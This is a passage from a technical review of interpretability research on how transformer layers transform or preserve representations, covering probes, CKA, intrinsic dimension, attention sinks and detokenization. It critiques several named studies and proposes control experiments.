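Eliasof tested whether vector length could explain the bottleneck by rescaling all token vectors to the same length. Effective rank still reached its lowest point between the first and last measured layers in 91% of cases, down from nearly 100% before rescaling. But he rescaled the vectors after subtracting their average, which a single very long vector can dominate. In the example, effective rank computed this way would still fall from 3 to 1.36. Rescaling before subtracting the average would be a stronger check.

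The location of the bottleneck also fits poorly with the claim about middle layers. Eliasof describes the bottleneck as a middle stage, but in Qwen2.5-7B it is at a relative depth of about 0.11, the fourth of 28 layers, which is early by most definitions. Attention and the MLP reshape the residual stream in opposite ways there, whereas the claim would lead us to expect mostly preservation and routing at that depth.

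These results cannot explain the sharper region in Zhang and colleagues' combined scores, because effective rank measures differences between positions while the model processes a prompt, whereas their scores measure changes in length at the latest position while it generates an answer. Opposite effects on rank also do not imply that a and m point in opposite directions at any given position.

### How much mixing attention seems to do

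In a 2021 study of BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that attention seems to mix information between positions much less when the analysis also includes the residual connection and normalisation. The share of mixing also fell in RoBERTa-base, another masked language model, from 84% to 16%.

Some earlier researchers accounted for the residual connection by assuming that it contributes exactly as much as attention. That assumption puts mixing at 49% for BERT-base, more than twice what Kobayashi and colleagues measured. Mixing also varied widely around the average, from 1.3% to 61.3% across individual tokens and layers in BERT-base. In the middle and later layers, masked words, which the model must infer from their context, drew relatively heavily on other positions.

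*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) later extended the analysis to MLPs, which can change how much each word's contribution matters. For example, suppose attention adds one word's contribution of (3, 0) to another's of (0, 1), giving (3, 1). If the MLP then sets the first number to zero and multiplies the second by five, its output is (0, 5), which comes entirely from the word that had contributed less.

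There is no obvious way to divide an MLP's output among the words, because applying a non-linear function to a sum doesn't give the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results. Kobayashi and colleagues used integrated gradients, which increases the input gradually from zero and adds up each word's share of the resulting changes. The shares add up exactly to the output of the non-linear step, and the rest of the layer is simple to divide.

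They then ranked the contributions of all pairs of tokens before and after each component. Their change score is one minus the correlation between the two rankings, so it is zero if the order stays the same. Averaged over layers, the MLP's score was 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. Normalisation scored higher, at 0.27 and 0.38, though researchers often treat it as a mere rescaling step.

The MLPs seemed to perform some composition themselves. The pairs they strengthened most included pieces of the same word and words that form a fixed expression. Frequent co-occurrence did not fully explain this strengthening, since the correlation between the two was at most 0.14 in any layer of BERT-base.

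The largest MLP effects came in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11 of BERT-base's 12 layers and in the early layers of GPT-2, rather than in the middle layers. Kobayashi and colleagues could not explain the difference between the models. The comparison is also old and small by current standards. Its largest text-generating model, OPT, has 125 million parameters.

Much of the MLP's effect disappeared once Kobayashi and colleagues included the residual connection and normalisation that follow it. In most layers, the residual vector was more than twice as long as the MLP's output, so adding it largely restored the original order of contributions. Normalisation then reversed more of the change by shrinking a few dimensions where the MLP's output was unusually large. When they ignored the 1% of dimensions that normalisation shrinks most, the MLP's score fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15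 to 0.02 in GPT-2.

BERT normalises the stream itself, so later layers receive the values reduced by this cancellation. GPT-2 normalises only the copy that the next sublayer reads, so the large values remain in the stream, where a later layer with different normalisation weights could still use them.

The same finding suggests a possible problem with MLP-only scores. If a few very large dimensions dominate an MLP's output, they also dominate its norm, so the scores may mostly track values that have little effect on the next sublayer. Zhang and colleagues' models are newer and may behave differently. Recomputing the norms after applying the next sublayer's normalisation weights would show whether the problem affects their profiles.

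### What holds for every choice of sublayers

In Qwen3-8B, the earliest layers lean towards preservation whether the scores come from attention heads, MLPs or both updates together. The choice of sublayers affects this part of the depth profile least. The scores don't measure how much these layers change the residual stream.

The evidence that the last layers return to preservation is weaker. The scores for heads and for combined updates both suggest it, but the MLP scores do not clearly do so. Composition is strongest in the middle layers for heads and in the later part of the middle for combined updates. It is therefore safer to say that composition is strongest away from the first few layers than to say it is strongest in the middle, and in Llama and Gemma even the safer claim depends heavily on including attention.

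None of the layer-level scores support the claim that outer layers route information, so the evidence for routing has to come from attention heads. MLPs cannot move information between positions, and the combined norm does not measure how much of an update came from attention or from which position.

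## What representations encode at different depths

Composition scores depend only on the lengths of updates. Zhang and colleagues also examined the content of representations, using short word patterns and models' answers to maths problems. They wanted to test whether middle layers turn information about particular words into information about abstract rules.

### One rule in two vocabularies

A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict a label from a weighted sum of a vector's components. Suppose a layer outputs (3, 1) when four words follow the pattern ABBA and (3, −1) when they follow ABAB. A probe can learn to use the sign of the second number. If the layer outputs (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) when different words follow the same patterns, the probe still works. If it outputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) instead, the old probe fails, though a new one could be trained to tell the patterns apart.

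Zhang and colleagues used this kind of transfer to look for rules that do not depend on the specific words. Their two vocabularies had no words in common, so the pattern ABBA could be "cat dog dog cat" in one and "oil pig pig oil" in the other. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third. They used six patterns (AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB), with 20 prompts per pattern in each vocabulary. They trained a probe on each layer's update in one vocabulary, tested it on the other, then swapped the vocabularies and averaged the accuracies.

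Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. In all five models, accuracy was higher in interior layers than near the ends, though the region of higher accuracy was broader in Qwen3-14B and less regular in Gemma 3 12B.

A fairer baseline is 50%, because the last three words of the prompt rule out four of the six patterns. AAB can only become AABA or AABB, and ABA and ABB also leave two options each. A layer could get the probe to 50% by writing only whether the latest word is new, repeats the first or repeats the second. For the probe to do better, the update has to contain information about how the two complete examples ended. Zhang and colleagues plot the accuracies but do not discuss this threshold. Testing the probe within each pair, such as ABBA against ABBB, would show whether the update holds the whole rule.

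An accuracy of 50% would still mean that the layer writes a relation between words in the same form for both vocabularies. But that relation would be much simpler than the rule, and a head that detects repeated words might be enough to produce it.

As a control, a second probe was trained to identify the last visible word from the same updates. Its accuracy fell at roughly the depth where the rule probe's rose. Only the shapes of the two accuracy curves are comparable, because the word probe had different labels, used compressed updates and did not have to transfer between vocabularies.

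The control is also based on the update rather than the residual stream, and the residual stream keeps the word's existing representation by default. The result is therefore evidence that middle layers add relatively little information about the visible word, but not that the model has discarded the information it already had.

Each probe's fixed penalty on large weights is not a good explanation for a peak in the middle layers. The penalty could make probes more accurate on updates with larger norms, much as a larger stream norm could have raised R² in Salfati's linear fits. But later updates often have larger norms, so this effect would tend to favour late layers.

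### Similar arrangements without a shared rule

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares how two sets of vectors arrange the same items. One builds a table of similarities between all pairs of items in each set, K and L, and centres both tables so that every row and column averages zero. CKA is then the cosine between the tables:

CKA = sum of K_ij × L_ij ÷ √(sum of K_ij² × sum of L_ij²)

Suppose each of four sequences is represented by one number, and the similarity of two sequences is the product of their numbers. If the numbers are 1, 1, −1 and −1 in one vocabulary and 5, 5, −5 and −5 in the other, CKA is 1 because it does not depend on scale. If the second set is instead 1, −1, 1 and −1, the sequences are grouped differently and CKA is 0.

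Zhang and colleagues paired sequences that follow the same rule in different vocabularies. The similarity between the two sets' representations, measured by CKA, rose in the middle layers, which they interpret as evidence of a shared representation of the rules.

Sequence length could produce the same alignment. The CKA test used ABA, ABB, AAB, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB, so half of its patterns have three words and half have four. A layer that represented only length would divide both sets into the same two groups and get a CKA of 1. The patterns in the probe test all have four words, so that test is the better evidence, even though its baseline should be higher.

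The choice of similarity measure can also raise CKA. The measure used for the main results gives 1 for a vector compared with itself and exp(−½), or about 0.61, for two vectors at the median distance. If all sequences were equally far apart in both vocabularies, the two similarity tables would be identical and CKA would be 1, even though neither set of vectors would contain any information about rules.

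Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space come close to this case. Two independent sets of 300 random vectors with 4,096 components would have a CKA of about 0.96. Real representations vary in far fewer directions, so their baseline should be lower, and it may not peak in the middle layers. Randomly re-pairing the sequences and recomputing CKA would give each layer's baseline.

### A dip and a peak in intrinsic dimension

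A curled wire sits in three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single number, the distance along the wire, identifies any point on it. Researchers can estimate the intrinsic dimension of a set of vectors from the distances between neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows in proportion to r^d, so a vector's twentieth-nearest neighbour is about 2^(1/d) times as far away as its tenth. This ratio is 2 for a wire, 1.41 for a flat sheet and 1.07 for a ten-dimensional set. Multiplying all the vectors by the same number doesn't change the ratio, so larger activations alone would not affect the estimate.

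Zhang and colleagues report that intrinsic dimension falls in the middle layers, and conclude that these layers form more compact representations. But Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a peak instead:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Dip at middle depth | Peak from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20 of 32, or 17 to 23 in OPT |
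| Texts | Answers to 50 GSM8K problems | Random passages from BookCorpus, the Pile and WikiText |
| Positions | Up to 30 generated tokens per answer | The last token of each 20-word passage |
| Vectors per estimate | At most 1,500 | 10,000 |
| Neighbours | The nearest 20 | A number chosen separately for each model, corpus and layer |
| Models | Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B | OPT-6.7B, Llama 3 8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral 7B |

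The estimators probably do not explain the conflict. Both use ratios of distances to neighbours, and Cheng and colleagues report that their estimates were robust to the number of neighbours. Small samples tend to lead to underestimates when the true dimension is high, which would flatten a peak but should not turn it into a dip. The choice of models is not an obvious explanation either, because Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are closely related.

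The texts and positions differ much more, and that difference could make both results correct. Intrinsic dimension is a property of a set of vectors, so it depends on the texts and positions they come from as well as on the layer. Suppose a layer replaces people's names with their roles and adds information about topic and tone. This could raise the intrinsic dimension for passages from novels, websites and encyclopedias, which differ in topic and tone. Maths answers hardly differ in either, so losing the names could lower theirs.

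Many of a vector's nearest neighbours in the GSM8K set may also come from the same answer. The estimate would then partly describe how the stream changes from one word to the next, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared only vectors from different passages. They note a similar discrepancy with earlier work by Valeriani and colleagues, who found the richest semantic information in a low-dimensional valley after an early peak. That study averaged over the tokens in a sequence and used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

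The dip may also be the valley after the peak. Cheng and colleagues found that the dimension dropped after the main peak and then rose to a second, usually smaller one towards the end. A dip at a normalised depth of 0.7 would fit that curve, but one at 0.4 would not, at least in four of their five models. Running both sets of texts through the same model with the same estimator would settle much of this.

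The two groups agree more about what the representations encode than about their dimension. Cheng and colleagues trained small non-linear probes on the representations at each layer. By the peak in dimension, the probes had become worse at recovering a sentence's length and identifying particular words in it, but they were at or near their best at detecting swapped words, implausible words and clauses in the wrong order. In OPT, where the peak comes later, accuracy on these detection tasks also levelled off later. Shuffled text produced no comparable peak, so the peak depends on meaningful language as well as on the architecture.

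Middle layers seem to make more abstract information available whether the measured dimension rises or falls. Neither a rise nor a fall alone indicates transformation.

### Compression by one very large vector

Another group of studies measures compression across the tokens of a single prompt. They use entropy, which is low when a few directions account for most of the token vectors' total squared length. This entropy is the logarithm of the effective rank that Eliasof used to compare sublayers, except that these studies do not subtract the average vector first.

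Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found in *Layer by Layer* that this entropy dips in the middle layers of Pythia models, and dips further in the larger ones. They interpret the dip as the model filtering out detail while keeping what matters.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) offers a simpler explanation. In many models, the first token's vector becomes thousands of times as long as usual after a few layers. Researchers call this token an attention sink because many heads then put most of their attention on it, although it carries little content.

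As with Eliasof's measure, one long vector is enough to cause compression. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The strongest direction holds at least as much squared length as any other, including that of the first token's vector. Its share is therefore at least:

(M + αR) ÷ (M + R)

Here α is the fraction of R along the first token's direction, between 0 and 1. If the first of 100 vectors has a length of 1,000 and the others have a length of 1, M is 1,000,000 and R is 99. One direction then holds at least 99.99% of the total, however varied the other 99 vectors are. If the first vector also had a length of 1, that minimum would be 1%.

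Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this by removing the first MLP's update to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The long vector did not form, the heads no longer attended mainly to that token, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the vector grows in several stages, and they had to block every stage to remove the compression. This is strong evidence that most of the entropy valley comes from one token.

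The explanation also fits Skean and colleagues' finding that entropy dropped sharply in the stream but only mildly in the sublayers' inputs and outputs. Normalisation shrinks the long vector before it enters a sublayer, so the sublayer's input should look less compressed than the stream.

The first token's long vector does not explain the dip that Zhang and colleagues found, because their vectors come from generated tokens and leave out the first token of the prompt. Other tokens, such as punctuation, can also have very large activations, but a few outliers would hardly change an estimate that averages over the neighbourhoods of up to 1,500 vectors. The rule probes and CKA also leave out the first token, because they use only the last position. The long vector is therefore a good reason to distrust entropy valleys as evidence of abstraction, but not to reject the tests of rules.

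It may still affect those tests indirectly by changing what attention does. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that models mix information between tokens in roughly the first 20% of their layers, and that attention sinks then largely stop the mixing until about 85% depth. A head that attends to the first token writes almost nothing, because that token's value vector is close to zero.

If so, middle layers route less than early ones, and more of any transformation there must come from the MLPs. But in the same study, the strength of the sinks in the middle layers varied with the prompt. In Mazaheri's experiments, attention moved task information at a normalised depth of about 0.6, so mixing seems to become more selective rather than stop.

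Attention sinks could also complicate the composition scores. If a head attends to the first token for most of a response, its series of norms may mostly reflect when it attends elsewhere.

### Which layers give the most useful representations

Skean and colleagues also compared how useful each layer's vectors are on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which require a model to classify, cluster or rank texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

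Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the tests on larger models and found the best performance between 25% and 75% of the way through the layers. They suggest that compression helps by concentrating the useful features in fewer dimensions.

Intermediate layers also beat the last one in BERT and in Mamba, a language model that does not use attention. Neither model has a marked entropy valley, so compression cannot be the whole reason. A result from genetics also suggests that the best layer need not be a compressed one. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) found a very long first-token vector and strong compression at layer 11 of Evo, a model trained on DNA. The study recommends taking representations from layer 10, just before this happens, partly because the numbers are more stable there.

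These results fit the claim that middle layers produce abstract information. But the stream at layer 16 includes the outputs of all earlier layers, so good performance at that layer doesn't show that layer 16 itself contributed anything important.

The decline after the middle is easier to interpret. If a newly trained classifier does worse on vectors from later layers, those layers have made some information harder to read, so they have not fully preserved it by the definition used here.

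The best depth also depends on the method used to read out the information. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear classifiers on questions from ARC Easy, a school science test, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then declined. When they applied the model's own unembedding to each layer, accuracy barely improved until about halfway and then rose towards the end. The middle layers held information useful for answering the questions, but not yet in a form the unembedding could use.

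### Objects, relations and analogies

Bogdan (2025) probed for information of increasing complexity rather than looking for one best layer (*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*). The simplest texts named a single object, as in "An apple", and the probe predicted properties such as whether the object is edible. Other texts tested relations between two objects, such as whether they belong together. The hardest texts contained analogies, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken", some with the words in the wrong order.

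In the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B, classifiers worked best at later layers when the information was more complex. In a test of relations similar to the cross-vocabulary probe, Bogdan trained a classifier on whether herbivores would eat a given food and tested it on carnivores, or vice versa. Accuracy peaked at layer 10, so the model seems to represent "this animal eats this food" in a form that does not depend entirely on the kind of animal.

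The order was less simple in the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, where relations and analogies were most readable in layers 12 to 16, then less readable, and then readable again in layers 25 to 33. The two peaks were clearest in the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers.

A further experiment suggests that the second peak may partly involve routing. Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the original text and probed the stream at the last filler word. Since the filler was always the same, any information about the objects at that point must have come from the earlier text. In the larger model, this information was most readable around layer 35, close to the second peak. He suggests that the model may build a local meaning first and combine it with wider context later, but calls this speculative.

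He attributes the double peak to scale, but this is hard to confirm with only two models, which also differ in version and possibly in training.

Bogdan also found that probe accuracy on the larger model's attention outputs went up and down between neighbouring layers. Successive changes had an average correlation of −0.33, which he takes as a sign of coordination, but independent noise would give −0.5 because a single high value produces a rise followed by a fall. The better evidence for coordination is that accuracy tended to rise and fall at the same layers in different experiments, with an average correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.06 in the smaller model. However, this could also happen if some layers simply write information in a form that consistently suits the probe.

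### Concepts a model could put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for reading representations that is tied more closely to what the model might say than a trained probe is. The lens estimates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would affect the final stream at the same position and later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 prompts gives one matrix J per layer. Applying J to a vector, then the usual normalisation and unembedding, gives a list of words that the vector tends to make the model say, now or later.

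Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting deeply. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens output was noisy and mostly uninterpretable. At intermediate layers, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "thoughts", which were neither in the prompt nor the next word of the answer. In the last few layers, it showed the next token.

This looks like strong support for a special middle stage, but it is a wide one. For the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B, Mazaheri used layers 24 to 59 as the corresponding range. Here it is next to the layers where Bogdan found the highest probe accuracy:

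| Information | Model | Layers | Normalised depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of one object | Llama 3.2 3B | 2–7 of 28 | 0.07–0.25 |
| Relations between two objects | Llama 3.2 3B | 8–12 of 28 | 0.29–0.43 |
| Analogies between four objects | Llama 3.2 3B | 10–15 of 28 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Relations and analogies | Llama 3.3 70B | 12–16 and 25–33 of 80 | 0.15–0.20 and 0.31–0.41 |
| Concepts the model could put into words | Qwen3.6-27B | 24–59 of 64 | 0.38–0.92 |

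Bogdan could read properties of objects in the early layers, so these layers contain concepts despite the noise. The lens may miss them because it averages over contexts. If a component makes "Paris" more likely in half of the prompts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero even though the model uses it in both. Effects from early layers pass through more non-linear steps on the way to the output, so they may vary more between contexts.

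### Readable here or computed here

High probe accuracy shows that information is readable at a certain layer and position, but not that the layer computed it. Probing updates instead of the whole residual stream, as Zhang and colleagues did, removes much of what earlier layers had written at that position. Even then, the layer may have repeated information already in the stream, or attention may have brought it from another position.

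With the word patterns, for example, the model could recognise ABBA by the end of the second complete example, perhaps in layer 8. A head in layer 16 could then copy that information to the last word of the prompt. A probe on the updates at the last word would detect the rule in layer 16, although that layer only routed it.

A probe may be able to read information from a representation that the model does not use. Mazaheri trained one linear probe to identify a passage's language from the residual stream at the position of a later question. The probe was right 81% of the time when the model had to name the language and 58% of the time when the task did not involve the language. With shuffled labels, accuracy was at most 9%.

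The Jacobian lens has a similar limitation. Mazaheri found three components that changed the lens's results by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the model's answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

For the word patterns, a more informative test would probe the stream at every position, before and after each sublayer. If a probe could read the rule at the end of the second example before the middle layers, those layers might only be copying it to the last word. If no probe could find the rule at any position until a particular middle sublayer had run, that would be much better evidence that the sublayer computed it.

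## What the first and last layers change

A language model reads text as tokens that often don't match whole words, and it outputs a score for each possible next token. In between, it combines pieces of words into representations of whole words or names, which researchers call detokenization. Zhang et al. and Urbina-Rodriguez et al. both say that their results agree with earlier findings that early layers detokenize and late layers do the reverse.

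These findings do not clearly support the idea that outer layers mainly preserve and route information. Combining "po" and "or" into a representation of "poor" looks like a transformation, and so does turning that representation into a prediction of the next word.

### Four proposed stages

Both studies cite Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, who divide a model's processing into four stages. They examined 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Deleting the first layer ruined the predictions of every model they tried it on, but much of their evidence comes from other experiments:

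| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features that depend on context | Probes that tell a river bank from a robbed bank work best in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Combine many signals into plausible next tokens | From about the midpoint, neurons that promote particular tokens become more common |
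| Residual sharpening | Remove features that no longer help the prediction | Near the end, neurons that suppress particular tokens become more common and MLP updates grow longer |

Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that one layer may take part in several stages. Feature engineering fits the claim about middle layers, but the other three stages cast doubt on the claim about outer layers.

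### From "po" and "or" to "poor"

Attention to nearby tokens shows where information could come from, but not that the model combines it into a word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested whether Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, does this. They split English words that the model normally reads as one token into two pieces, then measured the cosine similarity between the vector at the second piece and the intact word's vector, both taken from the second-to-last layer.

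For "po" + "or", the cosine with the vector for "poor" was 0.91. For "err" + "or", the cosine with "error" was 0.48, only slightly above the average of 0.43 between a failed split and the other word in its pair. The model's top prediction for the next token also matched the intact word's more often when the cosine was higher, 78% of the time in the highest fifth of splits compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

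The splits "err" + "or" and "po" + "or" both end in "or", so any difference at that position has to come from the first piece, and only attention can bring it there. Busigin and Pinter ran the model on "err" + "or" but replaced one layer's attention output at "or" with its output from the run on "po" + "or". In the first layer, the replacement had no effect. In the second layer, it moved the final vector 53% of the way towards the other word on average over 6,409 such pairs, roughly a rise in cosine from 0.43 to 0.71. Replacing the attention output in later layers had little effect.

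Other pairs shared the first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). For these pairs, replacing the second layer's attention output closed only 1% of the gap, because attention brought nearly the same vector from "fo" in both runs. Replacing that layer's MLP output closed 53%.

Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention sends a signal from a word's first token and the MLP combines it with the second token. In words of three or more tokens, the middle tokens also act as relays. Disrupting all the middle tokens at once lowered the final cosine similarity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words.

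The attention step looks like routing. Its effect comes almost entirely from the value vectors at the first piece, and three heads account for most of it. The signal points slightly towards the whole word's embedding, with an average cosine of 0.053 for those heads, so Busigin and Pinter describe it as a nudge towards the word. A plain copy of "po" could also point in that direction if the embedding of "po" resembles that of "poor". Comparing the signal with the embeddings of other words that begin with "po" would help distinguish these explanations.

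The evidence that the second layer's MLP combines the pieces is less direct. In the "folder" experiment, the MLP output might encode only "lder" and still push the result away from "food" when inserted. But the first layer's MLP also receives "lder", and replacing its output did not produce "folder", which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Inserting the MLP output from "ho" + "lder" would be a useful control. If the model still produced "folder", the MLP output would not need to contain anything about "fo".

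### When the pieces become a word

Combining the pieces of a word can require a non-linear step, even after both pieces are in one place. Suppose a linear reader has to score "carpet" and "hammer" above the nonwords "carmer" and "hampet". If the stream only holds the two pieces side by side, the reader can only add a number for the first piece to a number for the second. The scores of the two words then add up to the same total as the scores of the two nonwords, because both pairs use the same four pieces. The reader therefore cannot score both words above both nonwords.

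Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on Llama 2 7B in *From Tokens to Words*. They made nonwords by shuffling pieces of real words, keeping endings at the end, then classified each sequence as a word or nonword using the vectors most similar to the one at its last piece. Accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, rose between layers 2 and 6 and reached 89% at layer 13. It reached only 61% at the second-to-last piece, where the word was still incomplete, so the model does more than recognise familiar pieces.

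They also split single-token words such as "cats" into "ca" + "ts" and checked which input embedding was closest to the last piece's vector at each layer. Around layer 15, it was the original word's embedding in more than 80% of cases. Detokenization seems to finish much sooner by Busigin and Pinter's measure, since replacing the whole stream at the last piece closed 80% of the gap by the third layer.

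These results are compatible because the replacement test only requires the stream to hold enough information for later layers to finish the word, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' test requires the vector to look like the whole word. A stream that held "po" and "or" separately would pass the replacement test. The routing may therefore be mostly complete after a few layers, while the word becomes recognisable nearer the middle.

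MLPs appear to produce much of the whole-word representation. Kaplan and colleagues removed the MLP updates that resembled the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random updates had little effect. This test is partly circular, because they removed updates that point towards a word and then checked whether the residual stream points towards that word.

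A test with country names avoids this problem. When the researchers split the names into two tokens, the model still gave the right capital 88% of the time. Removing random MLP updates reduced accuracy to 74%, and removing updates that resembled the country's name reduced it to 41%.

Artificially split words might not be representative of words that models normally read as several tokens. To test such words, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last token's vector into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the full word in up to 64% of cases, even though the word has no token of its own. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer.

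The depth of detokenization also varies between models. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models. Those that use rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, closed 80% of the gap within one to five layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten layers. Their MLPs contributed most around the middle of the network, so these models build words partly in their middle layers.

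### The first layer as part of the embedding

Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer works as an extension of the embedding and depends only on the current token. This is true by design of Pythia's first MLP, which runs in parallel with attention and so cannot use attention's output from that layer. The experiment on Llama 2 7B also showed no sign that first-layer attention helps to join pieces.

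GPT-2 may be different. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) splits the attention scores in its first layer into six terms, one of which depends only on the embeddings of the two tokens. In one head, this term is higher for "tarian" attending to "Liber" than to any other token in the vocabulary. In another, the highest-scoring tokens for "Jackson" are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The terms for position favour nearby tokens, whatever those tokens are. First-layer attention can therefore gather pieces of words and names, although the weights alone don't show how much later layers depend on what it gathers.

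The evidence that GPT-2's first MLP acts as an extended embedding is stronger. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that subtracting the original token embedding from GPT-2 small's residual stream just after the first MLP slightly improved the average prediction loss over 3,000 documents, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers evidently don't need the original embedding, because the first layer has already written what they use. This fits with the successor heads that Gould and colleagues studied, which read the first MLP's output.

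GPT-2 small may be unusual in how well it works without the original embedding, because it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. A leftover embedding therefore tends to raise the score of the most recent input token. Removing it could reduce this effect while causing small losses elsewhere. Models with separate matrices might depend more on the original embedding.

An extended embedding can do more than recode the input. Whipp's linear maps captured most of the first MLP's output in three small models, so the MLP's work there is largely a linear recoding. But replacing the first MLP of Pythia-2.8B with a linear map, as Balogh did, severely damaged the model's predictions, so what a linear map misses can matter a great deal.

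### Reading a prediction early

Normally, only the final residual stream passes through the unembedding matrix. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an earlier stream, as if the remaining layers did not exist. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, every component contributes to the scores by addition. Leaving out normalisation, and writing U for the unembedding matrix:

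scores = embedding × U + sum of (attention updates × U) + sum of (MLP updates × U)

At layer 20, the lens shows this sum with only the updates from the first 20 layers.

Lad and colleagues found that the lens's predictions were uncertain through the early and middle layers, then grew more confident and closer to the model's final output from about the midpoint. Csordás and colleagues reported a similar change in Llama 3.1 70B, which is about ten times as large as the biggest model in the earlier study. Around the middle of the model, the overlap between the lens's five most likely tokens and the final five began to rise sharply, at about the same depth where the update cosine turns positive. They concluded that the second half of the model mainly refines the current prediction.

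This independent result supports the timing of prediction ensembling, but it doesn't distinguish ensembling from sharpening. The transition also usually came later in the Qwen2.5 models that Hu and colleagues tested.

The lens can also make a change of format look like a new prediction. If a middle layer stores the answer in directions that the unembedding doesn't read, the lens misses it. The answer then appears suddenly when a later layer moves it into readable directions. This seems to have happened with the school science questions that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used, where trained classifiers could read the answers at earlier layers than the unembedding could.

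### Neurons that promote or suppress tokens

Each MLP neuron adds its own output vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix shows how much it raises or lowers each token's score. Lad and colleagues looked for neurons with a strong effect on a few tokens and little effect on the rest. Among these, prediction neurons mostly raise the scores of those few tokens, and suppression neurons lower them.

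Here is how the two types could work together with a vocabulary of three words:

| Step | Scores for "Paris", "Lyon" and "blue" | Probabilities | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either neuron acts | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| A prediction neuron adds 3 to both cities | 3, 3, 0 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.79 |
| A suppression neuron subtracts 3 from "Lyon" | 3, 0, 0 | 0.91, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.37 |

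Entropy is highest when all the words are equally likely, so it falls as the prediction becomes more certain.

In the 16 models, prediction neurons started to appear around the midpoint and were most common at a normalised depth of about 0.85. Suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers. The lens's predictions improved fastest where prediction neurons were becoming more common.

The labels are based on the weights alone, which makes them less reliable for the Llama and Qwen models. These models use gated MLPs, where a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative. A negative activation reverses the neuron's effect, so a neuron labeled as a prediction neuron would suppress the tokens it is supposed to promote. Recording the activations on real text would show how often this happens.

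To test whether neurons work as an ensemble, Lad and colleagues trained probes on 32 neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction, so the signal is evidently spread across neurons. But probes usually improve with more inputs, and these made only a yes-or-no prediction, whereas the model ranks its whole vocabulary. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model combines the neurons in the same way.

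The evidence for residual sharpening is weaker. When Lad and colleagues ran a block of five layers from the second half of a model twice, the final prediction became more certain. They interpret this as late layers removing irrelevant features, but adding the same updates twice could also strengthen the leading tokens without removing anything. Repeating layers at about 80% to 90% depth also improved benchmark results, so repetition may do more than increase confidence. Updates grow again in the last few layers of Llama 3.1 70B, which is also consistent with a distinct final stage, but this growth could have causes other than suppression.

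### Two meanings of "transform"

If transforming a representation means making information linearly readable when it wasn't before, then detokenization is a transformation. The claim that outer layers mainly preserve and route information is then false as worded for the early layers that detokenize. The word-and-nonword classifier and the MLP removals fit this definition best. The first layer's near-zero update cosine in Llama 3.1 70B doesn't help decide whether early layers transform representations in this sense.

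Defenders of the claim could instead use "transform" only for computing relations between separate items, such as the ABBA pattern. Joining "po" and "or" would then just put a word already in the text into a more convenient format. Zhang and colleagues probably mean something closer to this, since they are interested in abstract rules, and their cross-vocabulary probe fits this meaning.

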